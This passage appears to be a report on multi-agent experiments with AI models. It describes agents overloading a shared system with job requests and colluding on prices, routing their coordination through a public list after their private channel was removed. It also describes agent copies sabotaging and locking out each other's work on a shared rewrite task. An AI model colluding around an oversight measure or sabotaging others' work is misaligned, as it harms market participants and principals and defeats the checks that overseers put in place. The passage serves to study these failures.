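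Copies of more capable models still tend to make the same choices, so they lack the protection that variety gives a human group. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a software project the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Agents told to maximise profit in a simulated market also colluded. When Anthropic removed their private channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

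The clearest improvement came in an experiment where agents had conflicting instructions from their principals. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But agents based on the Mythos models often locked the others out first, so the truce would have come too late if the interrupted work had been urgent.
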